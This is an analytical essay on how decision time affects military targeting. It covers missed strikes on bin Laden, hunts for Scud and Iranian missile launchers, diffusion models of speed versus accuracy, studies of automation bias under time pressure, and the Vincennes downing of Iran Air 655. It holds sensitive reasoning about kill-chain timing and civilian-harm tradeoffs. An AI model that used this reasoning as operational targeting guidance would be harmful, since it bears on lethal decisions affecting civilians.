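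On 20 December, intelligence indicated that bin Laden would spend the night in a house at the governor's residence in Kandahar. "Hit him tonight," urged Gary Schroen, the CIA's lead officer in the field. Senior officials met by teleconference. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, predicted that a strike would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders, and another officer estimated half as many. The officials also doubted the source, and hours had passed since the last sighting, so they decided not to recommend a strike. Later intelligence indicated that bin Laden had left his room before the missiles would have hit it, so the decision lost no opportunity and probably spared many people. The Joint Staff's deputy director for operations still thought it was "a shot we should have taken", a defensible view given the odds that night.

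In February 1999, bin Laden was visiting a desert hunting camp that guests from the United Arab Emirates were using. The military began preparing for a possible strike on 8 February, and informants expected him to be at the camp until at least midmorning on the 11th. By the 12th he had apparently left. The CIA had a detailed description of the main camp but could not locate his nearby quarters as precisely, and officials feared killing an Emirati prince. Schroen later called it a lost opportunity.

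The best chance probably came that May. For five days and nights, several sources reported bin Laden's movements in and around Kandahar. The missiles were ready, and a senior officer described the target as "a fat pitch, a home run". The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit complained that the government had passed up three chances in 36 hours. Accounts conflict on why no strike was ordered. CIA managers told their staff that the military doubted the intelligence and worried about bystanders, but the senior officer said the Pentagon was willing and had heard that Tenet gave the intelligence a 50-50 chance of being right. The 9/11 Commission noted that officials may also have been more cautious because faulty intelligence had just led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

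Officials lost this target because they refused approval, and slowness had little to do with it. They had time to confer, and shorter meetings would not have changed their answer. Al-Qaeda went on to kill nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, so the refusal may have done enormous harm, although nobody can know whether killing bin Laden in 1999 would have stopped the plot.

### Aircraft already overhead

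By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American aircraft could hit some fleeting targets within minutes. On 7 April, a B-1 bomber already in the air struck buildings in Baghdad's Mansour district about 12 minutes after its crew received the target. Intelligence had placed Saddam Hussein there, but he survived, and the bombs killed civilians. Speed in the final steps could not correct the intelligence behind the strike. Missile launchers also remained hard to hunt. Hvylya reported that the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann described the results in both wars with Iraq as "limited".

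Hoffmann argued that Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran was the first air campaign to hit mobile launchers at scale. Israel built its industrial approach to dynamic targeting over twenty years of development after its failure in Lebanon in 2006, according to the French foreign-policy institute Ifri (2026).

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Within a week, the Israeli military estimated that it had neutralised more than 60 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers, leaving 100 to 200 in working order, according to *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out* (Shoval, 2026). Progress then slowed, and on 12 March Israeli officials put the share destroyed at two-thirds, while two Western estimates put it at 60 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Iran's Missile Launcher Arsenal Holds Steady Despite Strikes* (2026). The launchers that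 were easiest to find were presumably destroyed first. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, thought that Iran might be protecting its remaining launchers by using them less.

These figures come mostly from one side of the war. Wartime claims from 1991 proved unreliable once investigators could check them, and the Iranian figures have not yet been checked in that way. Donald Trump's claim in June that Iran had 22 per cent of its arsenal left, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026), is not comparable because it concerned missiles rather than launchers.

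Dwell time in Iran depends partly on fuel. A launcher comes out of a mountain tunnel and drives to a site the Iranians have already levelled, where the crew raises the missile. A solid-fuel missile can then launch within minutes, but a liquid-fuel one first needs several dozen minutes of fuelling in the open, according to Ynetnews' *Game-changer partnership*. If the solid-fuel missile takes five minutes and the liquid-fuel one 40, a jet that can strike in five minutes has no time to spare against the first and 35 minutes against the second. A ten-minute review would let every solid-fuel missile launch but still leave time to strike the liquid-fuel ones, provided that the aircraft finds the launchers as soon as they emerge.

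Distance also adds delay. The hunt took place about 1,300 kilometres from Israel, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli Air Force estimates two weeks to break Iran missile fire*. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs about 87 minutes to get there, too long for either kind of missile. Israel therefore kept aircraft over Iran. Republic World's *Israeli Air Force Destroys 20 Iranian Missile Launchers, Hits Key Missile Hubs* (2026) reports that in one case, jets already there diverted within minutes to a valley near Qom and destroyed missiles in firing position. The article gives the number of launchers at the site as six, while the Israeli statement it quotes mentions one.

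Even then, there was "no way to get to everything," a drone operator said in JNS's *Inside the Israeli Air Force’s hunt for Iran’s launchers*. Bad weather and a shortage of available aircraft threatened to slow the response to launches, and tunnels made the launchers hard to detect, according to The Jerusalem Post. These are problems of finding and reaching targets, not of approving strikes. But the Israeli military has less reason to publicise slow approvals, so its accounts are weak evidence that approval added no delay.

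Russia's war in Ukraine shows how much depends on control of the air. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* contrasts Israel's success with Russia's failure, and lists accurate and timely intelligence among the lessons. Ukraine received its first American HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022, and outside observers first confirmed the loss of one in March 2024. Russia could not keep aircraft circling over the launchers as Israel did over Iran. The launchers' long survival doesn't show how often Russian forces failed to find one and how often they found one but struck too late.

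### Is approval the bottleneck?

Advocates of faster targeting often treat human approval as the slow step. The table divides each case by stage.

| Case | Finding | Identifying | Approving | Travel and weapon flight | What lost the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hunting Scuds, 1991 | Crews saw 42 launches but located a target in 8 cases | Launchers looked like trucks | No known delay | Aircraft already overhead | Finding |
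| Ground teams hunting Scuds, 1991 | Nights of searching | By eye | Unknown share of 50 minutes or more | Unknown share of the same 50 minutes | Probably relay and travel |
| Khowst, August 1998 | Warning of the meeting 12 days ahead | Bin Laden's presence likely but unconfirmed | Final agreement on the day of the strike | Ships fired later that day | Unknown |
| Kandahar, December 1998 | Same day | Officials doubted the source | Refused that night | A few hours to launch, plus flight | Bin Laden left his room |
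| Desert camp, February 1999 | Several days | Camp confirmed, his quarters uncertain | Never given | Strike preparations under way | Doubt about location and risk to Emiratis |
| Kandahar, May 1999 | Five days of reports | Officials disagreed | Refused | Missiles ready | Refusal |
| Iranian launchers, 2026 | The main difficulty | No public figure | No public figure | Minutes for jets already over Iran | Mostly finding |

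The cases do not support the general claim. Approval was the central issue only in the bin Laden decisions, where officials withheld it because they doubted the intelligence or feared harming bystanders. Software that transmitted their decisions faster would not have resolved either objection, though better evidence might have.

But approval matters more as the other steps get shorter. If launchers leave at random after 30 minutes on average, a jet that has to fly 87 minutes from Israel finds about 6 per cent of them still there, and a ten-minute review before take-off lowers that to 4. A jet overhead that can strike within five minutes catches 85 per cent, and the same review lowers that to 61. The review lets fewer than two more launchers per hundred escape in the first case and 24 in the second. A force that has improved its sensors and moved its aircraft forward can fairly complain about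 the time its reviews take, but even with the review it catches about ten times as many launchers as the force that has to fly from home.

The order of the steps also affects the delay. If the aircraft needs 20 minutes to arrive, staff can spend 15 of them estimating civilian harm without delaying the strike, as long as the pilot can still turn back. The review delays the strike only if it takes longer than the flight or must be finished before the aircraft is sent.

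### What waiting can buy

Waiting can reveal that the target is the wrong one or that civilians are with it. According to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat*, Afghan tribesmen working for the CIA reported in August 2000 that they had called off an ambush of bin Laden's convoy because they saw women and children in one of the vehicles. The CIA could not corroborate the story, and senior CIA officials had doubted some of the group's earlier claims. If it is true, a brief look from close range revealed civilians whom officials in Washington could not have detected through hours of discussion.

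Waiting longer can make a better weapon available. After the December 1998 refusal, officers at the Pentagon drew up plans to use an AC-130 gunship, which would have put far fewer bystanders at risk than a salvo of cruise missiles. But the aircraft needed bases and rescue teams in the region, and the government left the plan unfinished without arranging them.

Surveillance can also extend the time available for a strike. If a drone can follow a launcher when it moves, the launcher can still be hit after it leaves its position, and *T* becomes the mean time before the drone loses it. If that is four hours, extending a 20-minute chain by ten minutes lowers the chance of a hit from 92 to 88 per cent, compared with a drop from 51 to 37 per cent without tracking. The exception is a target that can do harm while the drone watches, such as a launcher with a fuelled missile, which may fire long before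 the drone loses sight of it.

In 2000, the Joint Staff wanted to shorten the time between sighting bin Laden and striking him, and the Predator drone was one result. In September it twice filmed a tall man in white at one of bin Laden's compounds, and analysts decided he was probably bin Laden. The Predator carried no missiles then, so a strike would still have come from ships and taken hours to arrive. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had already written that a verified location would not be enough. He wanted "data on pattern of movements" to give some assurance that bin Laden would stay put. This was a sensible request given the delay, because watching bin Laden longer would have given officials an estimate of his dwell time.

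But more watching does not always improve a decision. In Kabul, eight hours of video only strengthened the mistake, and in 1991 extra minutes with a sensor that couldn't tell a launcher from a truck would have helped very little. Waiting also gives more people a chance to expose the plan. In March 1999, the White House counter-terrorism chief, Richard Clarke, telephoned an Emirati official about possible links between Emiratis and bin Laden. Less than a week later, imagery showed that the hunting camp had been hurriedly dismantled, and the CIA lost a place where it had hoped to find him again.

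The value of a review depends on what it prevents and on what an escaped target will do. In the 30-minute example without tracking, ten more minutes of delay let about 15 more targets escape per hundred attempts. If the review also stops five wrong strikes, it is worthwhile when a wrong strike does more than three times as much harm as an escape. An escape does great harm if the target is a launcher about to fire at a city, but little if it is a truck that will return to the same depot tomorrow, because the attacker gets another chance. The officials who refused to strike bin Laden in May 1999 could not count on another chance, and they did not actively consider a missile strike on him again before September 2001.

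## What extra seconds do for identification and judgment

A review is worth its delay only if it prevents enough mistakes, and the figure of five wrong strikes prevented in the last example was an assumption. Nobody can rerun a real engagement with ten more seconds to decide, so most of the evidence on how many mistakes a pause prevents comes from laboratories.

### A model of looking longer

Psychologists often describe a choice between two answers, such as hostile or friendly, with the *drift-diffusion model*. An observer keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. Looking longer moves the total toward the correct answer at an average rate *v*, while noise of strength *s* pushes it up and down at random. The observer decides when the total reaches a threshold, *a* on one side or −*a* on the other. If both answers are equally likely beforehand:

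error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) explains that, for choices between two options, no other procedure reaches the same accuracy in less time on average than the sequential probability ratio test, which gathers evidence until it favors one option by a set amount. The decision time excludes the time needed to see the object and press the button.

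When *v* and *s* are both 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts errors from 12 per cent to 1.8 per cent and lengthens the average decision from 0.76 to 1.93 units of time. A unit might be a second with a clear picture or several minutes with a blurred one. Raising the threshold again to 3 adds about as much time but cuts errors by only another 1.6 percentage points. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the first increase is worthwhile when a unit of delay does less than about a twelfth of the harm of a wrong decision. The limit for the second increase is about a seventieth.

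People do adjust their thresholds. In a memory experiment reported in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, the fitted threshold was 0.08 in the group told to be fast and 0.17 in the group told to be accurate. But the rate of evidence also differed between the groups, so the instructions may have changed more than the participants' caution. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* describes effects of hurrying that a lower threshold alone cannot produce. According to *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat*, the basic model doesn't fit the data from either species. Fuller versions let the quality of the evidence vary from one decision to the next. The simple formulas can therefore indicate the direction of an effect, but their percentages will not match the performance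 of real crews.

### When more time does not help

The benefit of a higher threshold depends on the evidence that arrives while the observer is looking.

| Evidence | *v* | Errors, *a* = 1 | Mean time, *a* = 1 | Errors, *a* = 2 | Mean time, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 27% | 0.92 | 12% | 3.05 |
| None | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| Misleading | −1 | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |

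With no evidence, a more cautious observer takes four times as long and still does no better than a coin toss. Infrared operators in 1991 who could not tell a Scud launcher from a truck were nearly in this position. When the evidence is misleading, caution makes errors more likely, as it did with the eight hours of video in Kabul. The accumulated evidence drifts toward the wrong threshold, and a longer look makes it less likely to reach the right one by chance.

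A better sensor can improve both speed and accuracy. When an observer with the lower threshold gets good evidence instead of weak evidence, they make fewer than half as many errors and decide sooner. Speed and accuracy conflict only once the crew has the best picture it can get.

A fixed wait also works less well than a higher threshold. Suppose an operator decides at a threshold of 1 and must then wait another 1.17 units of time before he can fire. If he keeps weighing what he sees and goes with the balance of evidence at the end, his error rate falls from 12 to about 7 per cent. If he stops weighing the evidence and just waits, it stays at 12. Had he raised his threshold to 2 instead, he would have spent the same extra time on average and made errors in 1.8 per cent of cases. The higher threshold works better because he spends the extra time mostly on doubtful tracks, whereas a fixed wait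 adds just as much time to obvious ones. The fixed wait has one practical advantage, since a commander can enforce it but can't see an operator's threshold.

An incoming missile sets a maximum time for the decision rather than a minimum. Bogacz and colleagues also give the error rate for an observer who must answer at a fixed time *T*, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −(*v*/*s*)√*T*. With *v* and *s* at 1, errors are 16 per cent after one unit of time, 8 per cent after two and 2.3 per cent after four. A little extra time at the start of a very short window therefore improves a crew's accuracy a good deal, but a delay of a few seconds in such a window can also make the crew miss its only shot.

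Even a correct answer can come too late. In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) tested AI language models on tasks where the right answer keeps changing, such as deciding whether a call recorder should pause while a customer reads out card details. The slower, more accurate models had an outdated answer in force 42 to 47 per cent of the time. A fast model was wrong 35 per cent of the time because it judged badly. If the right answer changes every ten seconds, a system that always judges correctly but takes two seconds to respond is out of date 20 per cent of the time, and one that takes five seconds is out of date half the time. The best arrangement tested used a fast model to answer first and a slow one to correct it, and was right about 69 per cent of the time. These results are for software, not people, but a crew that launches a recallable interceptor and identifies the target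 during the flight divides the work in a similar way.

### When hostile tracks are rare

The formulas above assume that a track is as likely to be hostile as not, but around most ships and bases, nearly every track is harmless. Suppose 1 per cent of tracks are hostile, and a check flags 95 per cent of the hostile ones and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless tracks. Only 95 of the 590 flagged tracks, or 16 per cent, are hostile, even though the check classifies 95 per cent of all tracks correctly.

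A second check of the same quality, applied only to the flagged tracks, would leave about 90 hostile and 25 harmless ones. A flag would then be right 78 per cent of the time, though the second check would miss another five attackers. These figures hold only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both depend on a radio reply from the aircraft, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will fail both. Looking at the same display twice is worth much less than having another person look through a camera.

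Extra time has a large effect here too. When 1 per cent of tracks are hostile, an observer with good evidence and a threshold of 1 is right about only 7 per cent of the tracks he calls hostile. With a threshold of 2, he is right about 36 per cent. Because the starting odds are 99 to 1 against a track being hostile, he should wait until the total reaches 4.3 to be as sure of a hostile track as he would be with equal odds and a threshold of 2. A sensible rule would therefore require more evidence for firing than for letting a track pass, at least when attacks are rare and the harm from the two errors is similar.

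During a raid in which half the tracks are hostile, the same 95 per cent check is correct for 95 per cent of the tracks it flags, so a crew has much less reason to look again. But the crew has to estimate the proportion of hostile tracks itself, and a crew that wrongly believes it is under attack will trust every alarm too much.

### What happens when people have to shoot

David Bryant and David Smith, researchers at Canada's defence research agency, tested whether electronic aids help infantry avoid shooting their own side. In their 2011 study, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, 24 volunteers, mostly agency staff and students, guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and participants had to tell friend from enemy by uniform, weapon, gait and whether the figure was aiming a rifle.

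Each participant did the task under three conditions: without help, with a device on the rifle that lit up blue when the rifle was aimed at a friend, and with a hand-held map of friendly positions. Both aids significantly increased the share of enemies shot and reduced the share of friends shot, and neither aid was significantly better. In the model's terms, both aids improved the evidence. The researchers did not analyse response times because they could not tell when a participant had first noticed a figure.

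In a second experiment with another 24 volunteers, one of whom the researchers later excluded, the map showed positions from ten seconds earlier. Participants still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends. Telling them about the lag made no difference. When the map went back to live positions, the error rate fell again. A friend who had kept walking was no longer where the map showed him, and participants presumably took the lack of a marker at his actual position as a sign that he was an enemy.

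This experiment is evidence against a pause in which the operator sees only a frozen picture. It is not evidence against a ten-second pause in general, because it did not vary how long people had to decide. An operator who spends the pause studying the image behind a system's target recommendation may approve a shot at someone who has moved into view since the image was taken.

The instructions may also have mattered. Participants in earlier pilot studies had worried a lot about hitting friends and had been overly cautious, so Bryant and Smith told the new volunteers that the enemy was planning to attack an orphanage. Making people fear one kind of mistake may lead them to make more of the other.

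In another group of studies, participants have well under a second to respond. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues used a video game in which players had to shoot armed men and press a different button for unarmed ones. With 850 milliseconds to respond, players made few mistakes, and the man's race mainly affected how fast they responded. With 630 milliseconds, they made more mistakes and shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men. The shorter limit gave the players' expectations more influence over whom they shot. An operator who expects an attack could be vulnerable in the same way, but a 220-millisecond difference in responding to photographs is little help in estimating how many seconds he would need to judge a radar track.

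Studies that compare quick people with slow people are weaker evidence. In the solo part of *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, participants took 2.27 seconds on average and were right 67.4 per cent of the time. Those who took longer were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. But slower participants may also be more careful or motivated, so making a hasty person wait might not make him as accurate as they were.

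Perhaps the most useful study for choosing a number of seconds is about drivers. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter asked how long someone needs to grasp a traffic scene after paying no attention to the road, as the driver of an automated car might have to (*How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, 2017). Thirty-four participants each watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own.

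Participants placed the cars better after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The time a person needs therefore depends on what they are judging. Someone who returns to a screen may quickly learn where everything is and still not know which object is closing in.

### Machine advice under time pressure

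Many operators now start from the output of a *decision support system*, which finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to people, rather than from raw evidence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept such a recommendation without checking it. Mary Cummings argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that time pressure can make this worse. Once a computer has offered a solution, people tend not to look for information that contradicts it, and being in a hurry gives them another reason not to.

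Cummings later worked with Boussemart, Donmez and others on *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, which tested how people use automation under pressure. Participants had five minutes to match Tomahawk missiles to missions, either by hand or with help from software whose plans were always valid but usually imperfect. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly from MIT.

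Under high pressure, the odds of calling on the software doubled (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but performance did not change significantly. Relying on the software may have been sensible, since the best result under pressure came from a participant who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then changed one pair of missiles. Because the software never broke the hard rules, the study can't show whether hurried people would also have accepted an unlawful or mistaken recommendation, which is the case that matters most in targeting.

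Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accept a machine's answer (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021). Their 199 online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, and a simulated AI offered advice that was sometimes wrong. One design made participants decide before seeing the advice, another showed it only if they asked, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

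The 30-second wait came before the advice, so participants had time to form their own view. A *minimum hold* is a fixed time that must pass between a system's recommendation and the engagement, so an operator may spend it finding reasons to agree with an answer they have already seen. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that people rely more on AI when they have had little time to observe beforehand, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards. A force that can spare ten seconds may therefore do better to show the operator the track alone for five seconds and the recommendation for the other five. None of these studies tested that division on weapons crews.

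Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles to study AI advice with and without time pressure (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2024). They found that the kinds of AI assistance that worked best without time pressure did not always work best under it. A person's tendency to over-rely on the AI was an important predictor of how they used each kind. The same interface may therefore protect one operator but slow another down for little benefit.

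The number of options on the screen also affects how people experience the decision. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 online participants watched an autonomous delivery drone get into ten difficulties and had up to seven seconds to choose a remedy each time. Depending on the group, the AI left six, four, two or one of the six actions available, and participants could also reject them all. Those with one action available decided faster and more accurately because the AI had kept the right one. In the last round, however, every action led to a crash.

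Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the outcome than those with a choice, and felt that they knew less and had contributed less to it. Two options were enough to restore the sense of responsibility, which did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options. Participants rejected every option in only 44 of some 2,800 decisions, which is understandable because doing nothing could not save the drone.

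The group with one action most resembles an operator whose screen offers a target and an approve button. Faas and colleagues did not vary the time, so it is unknown whether that group would have felt more responsible with 30 seconds than with seven. In targeting, unlike in the drone task, rejecting the recommendation can be the right answer. An interface could make that clearer by showing "hold" as prominently as "engage" or by including an option to request another sensor.

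### Does time change moral judgment?

A commander who has correctly identified a launcher may still have to judge whether destroying it justifies the expected deaths of a family next door. The drift-diffusion model helps little with that judgment because there is no agreed right answer against which to count errors. Researchers can only test whether people judge differently when they have more time.

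In *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011), Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig found that extra time sometimes changes moral judgments. They ran two experiments using dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In the first, they varied the time available, and in the second, they told participants either to answer quickly or to think carefully. When a dilemma set a strong emotional aversion to killing against the number of lives saved, people who answered quickly were more likely to refuse to kill. They interpreted this using a theory in which refusal is a fast gut reaction and counting lives takes effort.

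If this result applied to targeting, it would complicate the case for deliberate friction, because more time would make some people more willing to accept a death for the sake of a larger gain. Their judgment might be better in a particular case, but it would not be more restrained.

Later work casts doubt on the effect. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States for *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016). Neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task changed their answers to four dilemmas of this type. In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer under pressure and then let them reconsider. Most of those who finally chose to save the larger number had already chosen it the first time. Neither study repeats Suter and Hertwig's design exactly, so the original finding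 could still hold for some dilemmas. But Tinghög and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their result should count for more. On present evidence, a few extra seconds probably do not reliably shift moral judgment in either direction.

The dilemmas also leave out much of what a commander does with his time. They state with certainty who will die and who will live, whereas a commander with another minute can ask whether the courtyard is empty, whether a smaller weapon would do, or whether the attack can wait until the family leaves. Afghan tribesmen reportedly called off an ambush of bin Laden because they saw women and children, not because their moral principles had changed. If time makes killing more restrained, it probably does so mainly by letting people learn such facts.

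### From volunteers to trained crews

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, who learned the task that day and risked nothing. Training changes some of the results. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues gave the shooting game to police officers and members of the public. The officers were faster and more accurate overall, and they used the same threshold for shooting black and white men, whereas members of the public needed less evidence to shoot a black man. Race still affected how quickly the officers responded, which suggests that training had improved their final decisions without removing the expectation behind them.

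Stress may affect well-practised steps less than judgment. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress they still carried out the steps on their checklist, but their overall performance, communication and later recall of the case got worse. For a missile crew, this would favour building a check into the drill, such as "read out altitude and course before firing", over just telling the crew to think carefully. Rehearsed checks also take less time.

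Poor displays can cause problems even for experienced operators. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, who designed a prototype decision aid for US Navy combat information centres, found that experienced officers periodically lost track of the situation when they used existing displays in demanding coastal scenarios. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Training can also increase trust in a machine. In the Tomahawk experiment, an experienced US Air Force officer who had learned to plan flights with a computer accepted the software's plan as good enough. The students who distrusted the software were not in the habit of planning with a computer.

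Attacks are also much more common in laboratory experiments than on a real watch. In Bryant and Smith's game, each path brought a friend in one trial and an enemy in another, and the next figure always appeared soon. A crew on a real night watch may see thousands of harmless tracks before a hostile one. Such crews could be quicker to dismiss a real threat than any volunteer, as the watch on the Stark was, and an hour-long experiment is unlikely to reveal this tendency.

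The exact number of seconds is the hardest result to apply to targeting. The driving study's figure of 7 to 12 seconds comes from people who watched animated cars on a three-lane road and had to judge speed by eye. An air-defence display shows speed and course as numbers, so an operator may need much less time to read those but longer to find out whether an airliner is due on that route. A proposal for a five-second minimum hold, which a later section examines, draws on studies of this kind. To get a well-founded number, a force would have to measure it on its own consoles, with its own crews and with attacks as rare as they are in service.

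## Airliners shot down by air defences

Air-defence forces have shot down several airliners by mistake, and in some cases investigators could time the decisions almost to the second. The time available to decide ranged from under a minute near Tehran to about two and a half hours over the Soviet Far East.

### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a half-hour flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis system recorded its radar data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the data with the crew's testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The table follows his chronology, with times in UTC and distances in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

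| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | Sent the first warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Reported a military identification code and a possible F-14 fighter; began warnings on the civil distress frequency |
| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 ft | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; one officer called out that it might be commercial |
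| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Held fire and pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Began to report to the captain that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Fired two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 ft |

The airliner climbed throughout and sent only a civil code. The military code probably came from somewhere else. The identification supervisor had aimed his query at the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, which Iranian fighters also used, and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The equipment did not track the aircraft automatically, so a military plane on the ground could have answered the query. The weather that day also carried radio signals unusually far.

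The false descent is harder to explain. The officer's assistant who coordinated information on air contacts called out falling altitudes, and was shouting by the end, although the altitude on his console was rising. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress and his certainty that the aircraft was an F-14 had made him distort the data without realising it. Fogarty also thought the assistant might have read out the range, which was falling, and that others took it for altitude. The large screens in front of the captain did not display altitude. The captain's air-defence adviser had a console that showed it, but passed the reports on without looking at it.

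About seven minutes passed between detection and firing. The captain, William Rogers, knew of a possible threat for roughly the last three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

Rogers had already delayed once, when his adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, because the ship had not detected radar emissions from a fighter. At about six miles a minute, the airliner needed more than a minute and a half to come within 10 miles. During that time he heard false reports that the airliner was descending, and nobody checked them, so the delay made the mistaken case for firing look stronger.

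### The checks aboard the Vincennes

The crew tried to warn the airliner by radio. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and four on the civil one. He thought the pilot, who was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres, was probably not monitoring the civil frequency either. The warnings described the aircraft by course and speed, so a pilot might not have realised they were meant for him. Only the last warning on the civil frequency, from the frigate USS Sides, included the airliner's code. Snopes counts seven warnings instead of nine and notes that the crew did not try the air traffic control frequencies.

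An aircraft's silence was therefore weak evidence that it was attacking. If an F-14 pilot would ignore warnings nine times in ten and a busy airline pilot eight times in ten, an unanswered warning raises the odds of an attack by only an eighth. Repeating the warning on the same frequency adds little further evidence. Radio orders can also cause accidents. A month earlier, a British Airways flight near Dubai followed another American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with a second airliner.

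The identification supervisor checked the civil flight schedule when the track appeared. Iran Air 655 was listed, but it took off 27 minutes late, which may be why he did not match it to the track.

Aboard the Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors thought the track was a regular civil flight. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because its course would take it past his ship and partly because an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. The Sides had an easier problem because it was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it. The ship had come under Rogers's tactical control about three minutes before he fired, but Fogarty records no message passing its assessment to him.

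A five-second pause would have helped only if someone had used it to read the altitude. The commanders disagreed about how much a correct reading would have mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it alone would have settled the matter, because an attacker could also have been at that altitude. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

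Thirty more seconds would have given the crew time to ask the Sides a question, but the aircraft would have come three miles closer. The crew feared it was an F-14 carrying Maverick missiles, which can hit a ship from 13 miles, so a real attacker might already have fired. A two-minute pause at 10 miles would have lasted until after the airliner had passed overhead. That would have saved the passengers, but it would have left the ship undefended if the attack had been real. The crew needed the extra two minutes earlier, with someone free to check with air traffic control.

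### Stress or command

Fogarty and his superiors mostly attributed the mistake to stress, expectation and lack of time. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep its remaining gun pointed at the boats, and loose equipment was falling from the consoles. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and everyone remembered the attack on the Stark. Crowe concluded that nobody aboard was culpable. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for not checking his information, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

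Critics have focused on how the ship got into that position. The Vincennes was chasing gunboats inside Iranian territorial waters, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), although its crew claimed to be in international waters when warning the airliner. David Carlson, captain of the Sides, later argued in a US naval journal that Rogers had been too aggressive. Rogers's defenders can point out that his superiors had sent him north to investigate the gunboats, that the boats had fired on his helicopter, and that headquarters approved the gunfire and the plan to engage the aircraft.

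A 1992 thesis described in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* examined organisational causes because earlier studies had concentrated on stress. Fogarty's findings give that approach some support. Rogers had seated his most experienced air-defence officer beside him as an adviser, which left the usual post to a man who had not finished qualifying for it. The adviser also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. Crist thought this arrangement had removed a second check on the information, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it.

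The two explanations are compatible. Stress can explain why trained men misread a climb in the final minute, and command decisions help explain why they were fighting so close to an airfield. At the airliner's final speed, 20 more miles between the ship and Bandar Abbas would have given the crew about three more minutes. It is still unfair to judge Rogers as if he knew what was on the recordings, because his team was telling him the opposite.

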